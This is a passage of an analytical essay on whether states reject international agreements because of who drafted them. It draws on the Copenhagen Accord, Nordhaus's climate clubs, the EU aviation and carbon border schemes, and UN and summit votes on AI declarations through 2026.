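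Safety tests for frontier AI are closer to IPv6 in this respect, because a developer that skips a test can still sell its model, and the country it works in stays connected to everyone else. The Budapest Convention suggests how a group of states might change that. Brazil joined for access to evidence that only parties could count on, and a testing agreement would need to offer its members something comparable.

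## Climate and aviation: can a club pressure others into its rules

Brazil joined the Budapest Convention for a benefit that only parties received. A club can also make it expensive to stay outside, and governments have tried this most openly in climate policy. Supporters of small groups hope that aid, market access or tariffs can get outsiders to adopt rules even when they don't accept the forum that made them. Critics expect the pressure to confirm outsiders' suspicions of the club.

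### Copenhagen, 2009

In December 2009 the 194 parties to the UN climate treaty met in Copenhagen to decide what should follow the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets. Working groups open to every party had spent two years on draft texts, one of which had grown to nearly 200 pages. The Danish hosts wanted to propose their own compromise and have a smaller group negotiate it. In *Sleepless in Copenhagen*, a dispatch from the conference, Bodansky (2009) called this approach the typical way to reach an agreement. But Sudan, Bolivia and Venezuela, apparently with China's tacit support, rejected it as illegitimate because it lacked transparency.

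Delegates then spent days arguing about procedure. On 16 December Tuvalu asked how the conference president would consult countries, and the vice-president in the chair replied that he was "consulting on how to conduct consultations", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Bangladesh, Egypt and Guatemala complained that he had not yet contacted them. Cuba pointed out that the session had opened at 10 p.m. instead of 1 p.m.

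Two days later, leaders of the major economies and representatives of regional groups negotiated the short Copenhagen Accord in private, without using the working groups' texts. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the last points among themselves. The Accord recognised the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and left each country to write its own pledge. It also promised developing countries $30 billion over three years and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020.

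The closing session lasted nearly 13 hours. Most negotiating groups wanted to adopt the Accord, but some developing countries refused because they considered the process "untransparent" and "undemocratic". They also disliked the result. Tuvalu's delegate, Ian Fry, compared the offer to "30 pieces of silver to betray our people", according to Wild Singapore News' *Copenhagen deal passed amid condemnation, disappointment* (2009). Circle of Blue's *Climate Deal Not Accepted By All, But Copenhagen Conference Makes It “Operational”* reports that seven states, including Tuvalu, Sudan, Venezuela and Cuba, argued that the Accord did not go nearly far enough.

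Seven states out of 194 could block the Accord because the parties had never agreed on a voting rule and so decided everything by consensus. On the first day, Papua New Guinea had asked for decisions by a two-thirds majority, warning that consensus produced "the lowest common denominator". Under a two-thirds rule, the Accord would almost certainly have passed.

Instead, the conference "took note" of the Accord, acknowledging the text without adopting it. The Accord became an unofficial attachment to a UN decision, and countries that supported it could ask the UN to list them.

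### The same content a year later

Inside Climate News' *Nearly 100 Countries Formally 'Associate' with Copenhagen Accord* gave an early count of 99 countries that had associated themselves with the Accord. Brazil, China and India had helped to write it, but they were among another 13 countries that supported it without associating. China and India did not agree to be listed until March 2010. The first official list had 112 parties, according to The Irish Times' *Climate pledges too weak*, and the countries that had submitted targets or plans accounted for over 80 per cent of emissions from energy use. The total eventually reached 141, or 73 per cent of the treaty's parties, according to UNFCCC's *Information provided by Parties to the Convention relating to the Copenhagen Accord*.

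Some of these governments may have endorsed the Accord for money. The Guardian reported in April 2010 that the United States was withholding $3 million in climate aid from Bolivia and $2.5 million from Ecuador because they opposed the Accord. American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published later that year described promises of aid to other governments. The late additions to the list include Burundi, Chad, Liberia and Mozambique, which stood to gain from the new funds, though poor countries also had good reasons to want a climate agreement. Bolivia and Ecuador still did not endorse the Accord. The sums were small, and both governments gained some standing at home by defying Washington.

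The parties met again in December 2010, in Cancún, Mexico. The hosts promised there would be no secret text and kept the negotiations within the UN process. The resulting Cancún Agreements contained most of the Accord's substance, including the 2°C goal, the national pledges, both promises of money and a new Green Climate Fund. This time only Bolivia objected. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared the agreements adopted.

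Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela opposed the Accord in Copenhagen but did not block its main content in Cancún. This is among the best evidence in this field that some objections to a forum are sincere. If silence counts as endorsement, support rose from 73 per cent of parties to over 99 per cent.

The forum's legitimacy can explain only part of the difference in support between the Copenhagen Accord and the Cancún text. Governments had to write to the UN to be listed as joining the Accord, but in Cancún they only had to refrain from objecting. The Cancún text was also much longer and covered adaptation and forests in more detail, which may have made it more attractive to some states. After the embarrassment of Copenhagen, few governments wanted to be responsible for the talks collapsing again.

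Within a year, most of what a few leaders had written in one day had become a UN decision. The club's text was useful, but the universal body still had to adopt it.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Neither forum dealt with the main economic obstacle to cutting emissions. A country pays the full cost of its own cuts, while the benefit spreads across the world. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide and $2.50 of that falls on the country that emits it. Acting alone, the country will spend no more than $2.50 to avoid emitting that tonne and will hope that others spend more. Economists call this *free-riding*. A declaration does not change this incentive, however legitimate the forum that issues it.

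William Nordhaus proposed a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015), an article in the American Economic Review. Members of the club agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach through a tax or a trading scheme. To penalize countries that stay out, members put a uniform tariff on all goods from them, regardless of the emissions from producing those goods.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 world regions, using carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club was stable. At the two lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $50, it took a clearly higher tariff to bring in that many, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff left the club well short of full participation.

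A simple version of the problem shows why high prices are so much harder. Let P be the carbon price, X the value of a country's exports to the club and t the tariff. A higher price forces the country to make more cuts, and each further cut costs more than the last, so the total cost rises roughly with the square of P. If k stands for how easily the country's emissions respond to the price, joining pays when

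tX > ½kP²

Suppose a 1 per cent tariff is just enough to make countries join at a carbon price of $25. The necessary tariff rises to 4 per cent at $50 and 16 per cent at $100. In the terms of the earlier testing example, light pressure can win broad acceptance only for a shallow rule.

The results also depend on some generous assumptions. The model assumes that non-members do not retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted trade law changed to make retaliation illegal. It also assumes that all club members apply the tariff and keep applying it. The club works best if its members import a lot, because large buyers can push part of a tariff's cost onto foreign sellers, which makes the threat more believable. Governments in the model weigh only economic gains and losses, so none refuses to join because the club wrote the rules without it, or because it resents the tariff enough to accept a loss.

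Gampfer's survey did not include the people who would pay the tariff, but its respondents in the United States and India preferred climate clubs that imposed sanctions on outsiders. Public opinion in likely member countries may therefore not be the main difficulty.

### Foreign airlines and the EU carbon market

The EU requires power stations and factories to hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. On 1 January 2012 it extended this requirement to every flight that took off or landed in Europe. An airline flying from Beijing to Frankfurt would need allowances for the whole route, including the part over China. The EU gave airlines most of their allowances for free at first and offered to exempt arriving flights from countries with equivalent measures. An airline that didn't comply faced a fine of €100 for each missing allowance and, as a last resort, a ban.

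US airlines sued, but in December 2011 the EU's highest court ruled that the scheme was lawful because it applied only to airlines that chose to use European airports.

In February 2012, 23 foreign governments signed a declaration in Moscow against the scheme, among them Brazil, China, India, Japan, Nigeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. They objected that the EU was regulating emissions outside its own airspace, and that the subject belonged to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The second objection, about mandate, had some basis in law, because the 1997 Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to work through ICAO. But by 2012 ICAO still had no binding limit on emissions.

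The declaration came with a list of possible countermeasures, and some governments acted:

- China forbade its airlines to take part without official approval. Airbus complained that Beijing was also holding up orders worth up to $14 billion.
- India told its airlines not to hand over emissions data.
- The US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary bar American airlines from complying, and President Obama signed it in November 2012.

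The European Commission had estimated that the scheme would add between €2 and €12 to a ticket. Governments do not usually start a trade dispute over so small an amount, so the cost of complying can't have been their main concern. They may have worried about the precedent, since a scheme that covered airlines could later cover ships or goods, or they may have meant what they said about sovereignty. A sceptic would therefore struggle to argue that the sovereignty objection was only a cover for money.

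Most airlines complied anyway. By May 2012 the Commission had identified only ten that had failed to report their emissions, eight of them Chinese and two Indian. American airlines filed their data even while their government was fighting the scheme, since airlines with passengers booked to Europe had little to gain from a dispute about jurisdiction.

The EU gave way before airlines had to hand in their first allowances. Airbus and several European airlines had written to the leaders of France, Germany, Britain and Spain to warn about jobs, and these governments did not want to lose aircraft sales. On 12 November 2012 the climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, announced that the EU would "stop the clock" for flights to and from other continents, to give ICAO time to reach an agreement. The system continued to cover flights within Europe. A dispute over process had also undone Hedegaard's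 plans three years earlier at the Copenhagen conference, most of which she had presided over.

### What the UN aviation agency adopted

ICAO's assembly promised in 2013 to develop a global measure, and in October 2016 it adopted CORSIA. Under CORSIA, airlines must offset part of their emissions from international flights by buying credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, such as forest protection or clean cooking stoves.

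Under CORSIA, airlines pay only for emissions above a baseline, which since 2024 has been 85 per cent of the 2019 level. If emissions on the covered routes were 100 in 2019 and are 110 now, airlines must together offset 110 − 85 = 25, or about 23 per cent of their emissions. Under the EU system they need allowances for all 110, even if they get some free. A CORSIA credit has also usually been far cheaper than an EU allowance.

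The scheme began in 2021 with 88 volunteer states and had 126 by 2024. China, India and Russia stayed out of the voluntary phases, although all three had demanded that ICAO handle the matter. Participation becomes compulsory in 2027 for states with a large share of air traffic, while the poorest and smallest countries remain exempt.

ICAO did very little for 15 years, then produced a scheme in less than four once the EU had threatened to act alone. I doubt the timing is a coincidence. The threat moved the rule to ICAO, the forum that outsiders wanted, where they agreed to a much weaker one. European pressure could be called a success if the main aim was to have a global scheme, but it is harder to call it one if the aim was to reduce emissions.

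We can also infer little from it about the size of D. More than 100 states joined the UN scheme, CORSIA, after 23 had rejected the European one, but the two schemes have very different costs, and several of the 23 did not volunteer for CORSIA either. The EU has kept the option of carrying out its threat. In 2023 its legislators told the Commission to assess CORSIA by July 2026 and, if it was too weak, to propose charging flights that leave Europe for other continents.

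### The carbon border charge

The EU's next attempt was the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. European steelmakers pay for their emissions, and the EU feared they would lose business to foreign competitors that don't. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists two aims: to stop production and its emissions from moving elsewhere, and to encourage emissions cuts worldwide.

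The charge covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers had to report emissions from October 2023, and since January 2026 they have owed money for them, though they buy the first certificates only in 2027. The EU will phase in the full charge by 2034, as it withdraws the free allowances that its own producers receive. If e is the emissions from making a product, the full charge is

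charge = e × (EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad)

If producing a tonne of steel caused 2 tonnes of emissions and the EU carbon price is €80 per tonne of emissions, the importer owes €160. If the country of origin already charges €30 per tonne of emissions, its treasury has collected €60 and the EU collects the other €100. The total charge is the same in both cases, so a foreign government can introduce a carbon price without raising its exporters' costs in Europe, and it keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU.

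Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, this charge doesn't penalise a country for staying out of a club, because a clean steel plant in a country without a carbon price pays little. It also doesn't apply to most trade. On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators agreed to add 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium from 2028, which would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Even the larger figure is only about a tenth of the EU's goods imports. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reported that the deal still needs formal adoption and would allow temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances".

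Nordhaus thought that duties on carbon content would do little to bring countries into a club, partly because they apply to so few goods. If a country made 100 million tonnes of steel and sold 5 million of them to the EU, a charge of €100 a tonne would leave its exporters with a bill of €500 million. A carbon price with the same effect per tonne on all its steel would cost the industry €10 billion. The country could also reduce the charge by sending Europe steel from its cleanest plants, without changing anything else.

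### Who objects to the charge

The EU wrote its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism through its own legislature, where no other country has a seat, and never asked other countries to sign it. India and South Africa have repeatedly criticised the mechanism as unilateral (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, 2026). According to the same chapter, many developing countries experience EU rules on carbon, deforestation and corporate conduct as a "tightening web" that leaves less room for late industrialisers. Russia opened a dispute over the mechanism at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. In August 2026, BRICS environment ministers meeting in Delhi rejected carbon border charges as trade barriers (Choubey, *BRICS Ministers reject carbon border adjustment mechanisms as trade barriers*, 2026).

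Many of these complaints are as much about money as about who wrote the rules. At the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, a group called the Like-Minded Developing Countries said such measures reverse the flow of finance by making poor countries pay rich ones. This account comes from Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports their position. The EU could test how much of the opposition is about money by returning the revenue to the countries where the goods come from. If India still objected after getting the money back, its objection to Europe writing the rule would look more convincing.

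The dispute has now reached a universal body, the UN General Assembly. Its Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, passes a resolution on trade every year, and recent versions have included language against border charges. In November 2025 the EU proposed deleting that language and lost by 103 votes to 54, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Economic and Financial Committee*. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the charge was non-discriminatory and complied with trade law. Russia called such measures protectionism "under the pretext of protecting the environment". In the same debate, India warned that trade agreements among some WTO members create "exclusive clubs", which suggests that its dislike of such forums goes well beyond this charge.

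A year later, in the same session that split over a Russian draft on AI, the committee rejected an amendment on the border-charge language by 110 votes to 50, with 5 abstentions, EconoTimes reported. The count was similar to the previous one, which suggests that the EU had again tried to remove the language. The committee then approved the whole trade text by 134 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. The United States, Argentina and Israel voted against, and the American delegate argued that such discussions belonged in bodies like the WTO, not the General Assembly.

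These votes show that a large majority of governments reject the European charge, but not how much they would give up to end it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, that many developing countries were ready to adopt the main political text of the November 2026 climate conference in Turkey, even though it fell short on trade measures such as the border charge. The text failed over the EU's demand for a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. These governments object to the charge, but apparently not enough to have blocked a climate agreement over it.

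### What the charge has changed abroad

Several countries have started or extended carbon pricing since the EU announced the border charge. Turkey is the clearest case of European influence. It sends about 40 per cent of its exports to the EU, and in July 2025 its parliament passed a climate law that sets up an emissions trading system. Britain plans its own border charge from January 2027. In May 2025 it agreed to work on linking its carbon market to the EU's, which would exempt British exporters from the EU charge.

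Elsewhere the link to the EU's border charge is weaker. Brazil adopted a carbon market law in December 2024. In 2025 China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, which are all subject to the EU charge, but China had long planned to add heavy industry. India created a carbon credit trading scheme in 2023, with targets for industries that include steel and aluminium. The Indian government also wants to save energy and attract investment, so it is unclear how much of the scheme is due to the EU.

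India's behaviour still resembles its approach to the cybercrime treaty. It publicly rejects a European rule while building a compatible scheme at home, which lets it keep revenue and reduce charges at the border without endorsing the rule.

The EU has also been more flexible with the United States than with weaker critics. In a joint statement in August 2025, it promised to work on applying the charge more flexibly, after the US complained about the burden on small firms. India and South Africa had been complaining about the charge for longer. Concessions that depend on a critic's power give weaker countries another reason to doubt that the rule is about climate.

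### Compliance without acceptance

An Indian steelmaker that files its emissions data to sell in Rotterdam is complying with the European rule, but India has not accepted that rule. In the earlier model, State C refused a club's text with a total of −4 because it saw little value in the text and disliked the sponsor. A penalty worth 5 for refusing would bring C to +1, and it would sign. C's view of the forum's legitimacy, L, would not rise, and it might fall if C resented the penalty.

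Removing the pressure can show whether a club has won acceptance or only compliance. When the EU suspended its rule for intercontinental flights in 2012, before any allowances were due, no government outside Europe made its airlines pay for the emissions of those flights. The airlines had complied with the reporting rules because of the penalty, and they had no reason to go further once it was gone. A government that had accepted the rule would keep it in its own law, defend it against critics and perhaps ask others to follow it. Turkey's trading system might one day survive without outside pressure, because a domestic agency and domestic companies will by then have an interest in keeping it.

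For some purposes, compliance is enough. Burning less coal at a steel mill cuts emissions, whatever the reason for doing it. But a rule that rests on pressure lasts only as long as the pressure, and the people who have to follow it will look for ways around it. Evasion is a worse problem where violations are easy to hide.

Pressure works only if outsiders need what the club can withhold and complying costs them less than going without it. Both the aviation scheme and the border charge met that condition for most companies. The club must also be able to withstand retaliation. The EU's aviation scheme failed this test because China could punish one European manufacturer that four governments cared about. With the border charge, the EU bills importers on its own territory, phases in the cost over years and credits foreign carbon prices, which makes it harder for other states to retaliate as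 painfully. Finally, the club must be able to measure compliance. It can estimate the emissions from a tonne of steel quite well, at least if it can send someone to check the plant.

Belfield's proposal to deny advanced chips to states without certified AI regulation would give a club strong leverage over most countries but almost none over the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

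## Which AI declarations states have refused, and the reasons they gave

None of the AI declarations issued since 2023 imposes a tariff or a fine on states that stay out. States therefore face less pressure to sign them than to accept Europe's carbon rules, so their choices are better evidence of their views. But governments that decline to sign rarely say why.

The two tables in this section sort refusals by the reason the government itself gave. "Mandate" and "sponsor" refer to the same complaints as before, and "forum" covers only complaints about who took part in making the text. "Content" means the government wanted a different text. "Procedure" means it accepted the body but objected to how or when the sponsors handled the text. "Silent" means no public explanation is known. Summits and coalitions produced eight of the texts.

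| Date | Text | States present or invited | Endorsements | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, first REAIM summit, The Hague | About 80 | About 60 | Israel: silent |
| February 2023 | US political declaration on military AI | Open to any state | 58 by November 2024 | China: silent |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 29, with the EU | 29 | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | About 30, with the EU | 28 | China: silent |
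| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, second REAIM summit, Seoul | Nearly 100 | About 60 | China: silent |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 100 | About 60 | United Kingdom: content. United States: silent |
| February 2026 | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña | 85 | 35 | United States and China: silent |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Over 100 | 88, with international organisations | None by a leading AI power |

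The other seven come from the UN General Assembly, where all 193 members can vote. The figures give votes in favour, against and abstaining.

| Date | Text and main sponsor | Result | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe AI for sustainable development (United States) | No vote, over 120 co-sponsors | None |
| July 2024 | Building AI capacity (China) | No vote, over 140 co-sponsors | None |
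| December 2024 | Military AI (Netherlands and South Korea) | 159–2–5 | Russia: content and sponsor. North Korea: silent |
| August 2025 | Terms of the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | No vote | None |
| November 2025, in committee | Military AI (Netherlands and South Korea) | 163–5–5 | United States: mandate. Russia: all five reasons |
| November 2025, in committee | AI in nuclear command systems | 115–8–44 | The United States and Russia opposed it |
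| November 2026, in committee | Support for the Panel and Dialogue (Russia) | 79–57–47 | United States: content. EU, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand: procedure |

### Seven refusals and one explanation

The first table lists seven cases in which a government sent a delegation to a summit but refused its text: three by China, two by the United States, and one each by Britain and Israel. Only Britain gave reasons, with a government spokesperson saying that the Paris statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security.

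The United States gave no formal reason for refusing the same text. In a speech at the summit, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. If that was the reason, the two governments wanted opposite changes, since Britain found the text too vague about governance and the United States wanted less governance. Adopting the Paris statement at the UN would not have met either government's objection.

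China endorsed the texts from The Hague, Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but declined both Seoul texts and the one from A Coruña. All seven meetings were invitation-only, so a general objection to such meetings doesn't explain its refusals. The 2024 military blueprint included a passage on keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but that passage alone was probably not the obstacle, because Xi Jinping agreed to the same principle with President Biden two months later.

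US decisions on whether to endorse these texts correlate more closely with who was president than with the type of forum. Under Biden, the United States endorsed every summit text in the table and launched its own declaration. Under Trump, it declined to endorse the texts in Paris and A Coruña but endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, where its delegate "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The New Delhi text is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, so endorsing it was largely consistent with that position.

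Most of the other governments that stayed out are less prominent. Fifty of those present in A Coruña did not sign, nor did roughly 35 in Seoul and 40 in Paris. Almost none gave a reason. Some may have disliked being handed a finished text, but others may have sent delegates without authority to sign, or had defence ministries that could not review the 20 principles in time. Their silence therefore doesn't show whether they objected to the forum.

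Russia made the best-documented objection to the summits as a forum, but its objection doesn't count towards the legitimacy discount because it wasn't invited. None of the seven refusals by states that were present cited the forum.

### What Russia voted against

Delegates voted separately on 14 paragraphs of the 2025 UN resolution on military AI, which gives more detailed evidence of their motives. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) records Russia's objections before the votes. Russia said the draft promoted an exclusively Western approach, exaggerated the risks of AI, and relied on criteria for "responsible use" that are unknown to international humanitarian law. It also complained that the text promoted "non inclusive" formats, above all the REAIM summit.

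Russia also objected to three days of informal talks that the draft would set up in Geneva. It said the text did not make clear who could observe, what status the final report would have or how states would approve it. Russia also thought the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. The UN secretariat estimated that the talks would cost $77,600 in total, so the expense can't have been a serious obstacle.

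Russia then said it would vote against the paragraphs on responsible use, on the participation of companies and civil society, and on the Geneva talks, but would only abstain on the two it had criticised for promoting the summits. The committee kept the first of those two by 146 votes to none with 10 abstentions, and the second by 149 votes to none with 7 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

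When states voted separately on the reference to the summits, neither Russia nor any other state voted against it. The 149 votes in favor were nearly 90 more than the number of states that had endorsed the summit's own text in Seoul. Most governments outside that group were evidently willing to let a universal body refer to the summit. But accepting a reference commits a government to much less than endorsing the text does, so the votes don't show that these governments would have signed the blueprint.

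At the same meeting, the committee voted differently on a paragraph in a resolution on disarmament and development. The paragraph referred to the final document of a 2024 summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Kampala. Israel opposed the reference because many countries, including Israel, "were not involved in its drafting" and did not agree with its content. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected that the document contained many statements contrary to their positions. The committee kept the paragraph by 112 votes to 3, with 49 abstentions.

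Israel's argument against a group of mostly developing countries is the same one Russia makes about REAIM. The Kampala document was far broader than a summit text on military AI, so more states had something in it to dislike. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that Western-led groups meet unusual resistance at the UN.

Other critics of the military AI draft had different reasons:

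- Belarus abstained because the draft did not define its key concepts, and because it wanted existing bodies to handle the subject, including the Disarmament Commission and the expert group on autonomous weapons.
- Iran abstained because it found "responsible application" ambiguous and restrictive. It also thought it premature to say that existing law fully applies to AI, and warned against a few countries monopolising new technology.
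- The United States voted no because the resolution risked leading to a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare reports.

The Disarmament Commission is also open to every UN member, so moving discussion of military AI to a universal body did not settle where it belongs. States can still disagree about which universal body should host it.

### Do UN texts draw more support?

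Support for military AI texts seems much greater at the UN than at the summits, but the gap is smaller when similar acts of support are compared. Co-sponsoring a UN draft is similar to endorsing a summit text, because in both cases a state voluntarily puts its name to the document. The Dutch delegate told the committee in November 2025 that 63 states had co-sponsored the resolution.

| Act of support for a text on military AI | States |
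|---|---|
| Vote for the UN resolution, November 2025 | 163 |
| Co-sponsor the UN resolution, November 2025 | 63 |
| Endorse the REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 |
| Endorse the REAIM text, February 2026 | 35 |

About as many governments co-sponsored the UN draft as signed the blueprint, even though all 193 UN members could co-sponsor the draft and fewer than 100 governments attended the summit in Seoul. Co-sponsoring and signing are not fully comparable, because a delegation that likes a draft may not bother to co-sponsor it when its vote will count just the same. But the figures suggest that much of the gap between the 163 votes for the draft and the 60 signatures on the blueprint comes from how little a government has to commit to when it votes.

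It is a little fairer to compare the two votes of support using only the states that attended A Coruña. If 163 of the UN's 193 members voted for the 2025 resolution, 30 did not. Even if all 30 went to A Coruña three months later, at least 55 of the 85 governments there (65 per cent) had voted for the UN text. Only 41 per cent signed at A Coruña, so the gap was at least 23 percentage points.

How much of it could be due to wording? The disarmament committee voted on a stricter AI text on the same day, which gives some idea. The resolution on nuclear command systems, as reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. By Klare's count, 115 states voted for it and 166 for the general resolution on military AI. (Reaching Critical Will puts the second figure at 163, and the Briefing Book gives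 118 votes for the nuclear text.)

Klare's figures imply that the nuclear text received 51 fewer votes, or 26 per cent of the UN's members, in the same forum on the same date. The sponsors may have mattered, and nuclear weapons divide states more than most subjects do. But a change of content within the UN moved support by more than the minimum gap of 23 points between the UN and A Coruña. The forum may also have made a difference, but these votes don't show that it did.

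China's record comes closest to what we would expect from a state that objected to the forum. In July 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" and expressed support for a possible General Assembly resolution on military AI, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI Access*. That September China declined to endorse the REAIM blueprint, and by the end of the year it had voted for the UN resolution. However, the UN text was much softer, and China had endorsed a REAIM text in The Hague in 2023.

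The United States voted against the UN resolution in November 2025 and then declined to sign the A Coruña text on military AI in February 2026. If its real objection were to the UN, it should have been readier to sign the second text, which came from a meeting of mostly friendly states. At least one of these decisions must therefore have had another cause, such as the administration's dislike of restrictions on AI.

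The UN can win wide support for a text on civilian AI when the draft asks little of states. The General Assembly adopted the American resolution without a vote in March 2024, as UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported, and the Chinese one followed in July. China co-sponsored the American text and the United States supported the Chinese one, so a rival's sponsorship did not stop either country from backing a text. Both resolutions were mainly about development.

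There were more co-sponsors (over 120) than endorsements in New Delhi (88), but the co-sponsors were only about 62 per cent of those who could have joined. The share in New Delhi may well have been higher.

Small differences in any of these counts mean very little. Reaching Critical Will's records show that a 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons won 156 votes in committee and 164 in the full Assembly. Some delegates miss the first vote and take part only in the second, so attendance alone could explain a gap of eight states that looks like an effect of the forum.

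### The Russian draft of November 2026

A universal forum does not reliably produce agreement, even on support for bodies it created by consensus. In the autumn of 2026, Russia put forward a draft resolution in the Second Committee supporting two UN bodies that the General Assembly had created that way. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.

Russia described its draft UN resolution on AI as a way for governments to review the first year of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The draft affirmed the UN's central role in coordinating global discussion of AI and called for technology transfer, linguistic diversity and stronger "digital sovereignty", according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) from RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) adds that the text had 13 paragraphs,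 left out military uses and called for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft.

Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes, which relays the UN's press release, gives 47, while RAPSI, Kommersant and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) all give 42. Turnout in the committee's votes on trade and sandstorms, reported in the same release, supports the higher figure. Those votes total 184 and 183 states, and the AI vote totals 183 with 47 abstentions but 178 with 42. But the trade vote also had 47 abstentions, so someone may have copied the wrong number. The yes and no votes are the same in every account. The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December 2026.

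EconoTimes summarises what the critics said:

| State or group | Vote | Stated reason | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others | Content |
| EU, represented by Ireland | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before substantive talks | Procedure |
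| United Kingdom | Against | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus | Procedure |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections | Procedure |
| Zambia | Abstained | Developing countries had no secured resources to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue | None of the five |

The American objection to the draft probably concerned open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change. RAPSI reports that critics accused Russia during the negotiations of paying too much attention to it. The United States usually objects to the UN's mandate, so this complaint about content suggests that it will also object to specific wording it disagrees with.

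Britain's reason hardly explains its vote. A text lacks consensus when states vote against it, and Britain was one of those states.

The procedural complaints have substance. Critics said the Russian draft quoted selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue, a document that governments had not negotiated. When the Assembly adopts a resolution that quotes such a document, it endorses the chosen passages, and states can cite them in later talks. A government that had accepted a discussion without a negotiated outcome could reasonably feel that Russia was seeking one afterwards. Mexico voted for the draft but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had given the two bodies.

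Russia answered that the text created no duplicate processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the drafters had removed the most problematic passages and taken up proposals from regional groups. He said that they had not meant to split the consensus on AI, and that Western states had voted no because they disliked the text's emphasis on helping developing countries and its concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology.

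In Sputnik's report, Chumakov also said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations". But many developing countries did not support it. The Group of 77 has 134 members, and at least three of the 79 yes votes (from Russia, Belarus and Mexico) came from outside it, so at most 76 members voted for the draft and at least 58 did not. Paraguay, a member, voted against it.

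Zambia was hardly following a Western line, since it had joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization four months earlier. It wanted money for delegates to attend the next Dialogue. Zambia already has a seat there, but the seat is of limited use if it cannot afford to send an expert. Its argument against the text, which was presented as strengthening a universal body, concerned input legitimacy, meaning whether states can take part in making the rules.

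### Why a universal forum did not produce consensus

UN committees can approve a draft by a majority of those voting yes or no, not counting abstentions. With 57 states against, Russia needed only 58 in favour, so it could win without satisfying the EU, Canada or Zambia. To get a text adopted without a vote, negotiators have to keep making concessions until nobody objects, as governments did for the two bodies' terms in August 2025. In November 2026 Russia stopped making concessions earlier and won the vote, but 104 states opposed the text or declined to support it.

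Such votes are normal. The disarmament committee adopted 63 texts in its 2025 session and put 49 of them to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations. The Second Committee approved the Russian draft in a batch of 13 texts, 12 of them by recorded vote. All states have a say in the decisions of a universal body, but their interests still differ.

Russia's sponsorship probably mattered too, although none of the critics EconoTimes quotes mentioned it. United Nations (2025) voting records show that a year earlier only the United States and Argentina voted against another Second Committee text, on technology for development. Britain and Ukraine voted for it, so European governments do not oppose such texts in principle.

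A Russian text was likely to face more suspicion while Russia was at war in Ukraine, and its four co-sponsors could do little to reassure Western governments. But the draft was also specifically about AI governance and came before a review of the UN's digital agreement, so the difference of 55 no votes between the two texts can't all be due to the sponsor. If Brazil or Kenya proposed the same text with the same timing and the EU still voted no, the EU's procedural reasons would look like its real ones.

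The Russian draft won the votes of 41 per cent of the UN's members, the same share as signed the A Coruña text, which had the lowest rate of endorsement of any summit text in the table. Support ranged from 41 per cent to unanimous acceptance for the UN's AI texts, and from 41 per cent to 100 per cent (at Bletchley) for the summit texts. Because support varies so much within each type of forum, the type is a poor predictor of how many states will support a text.

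### Texts on frontier safety

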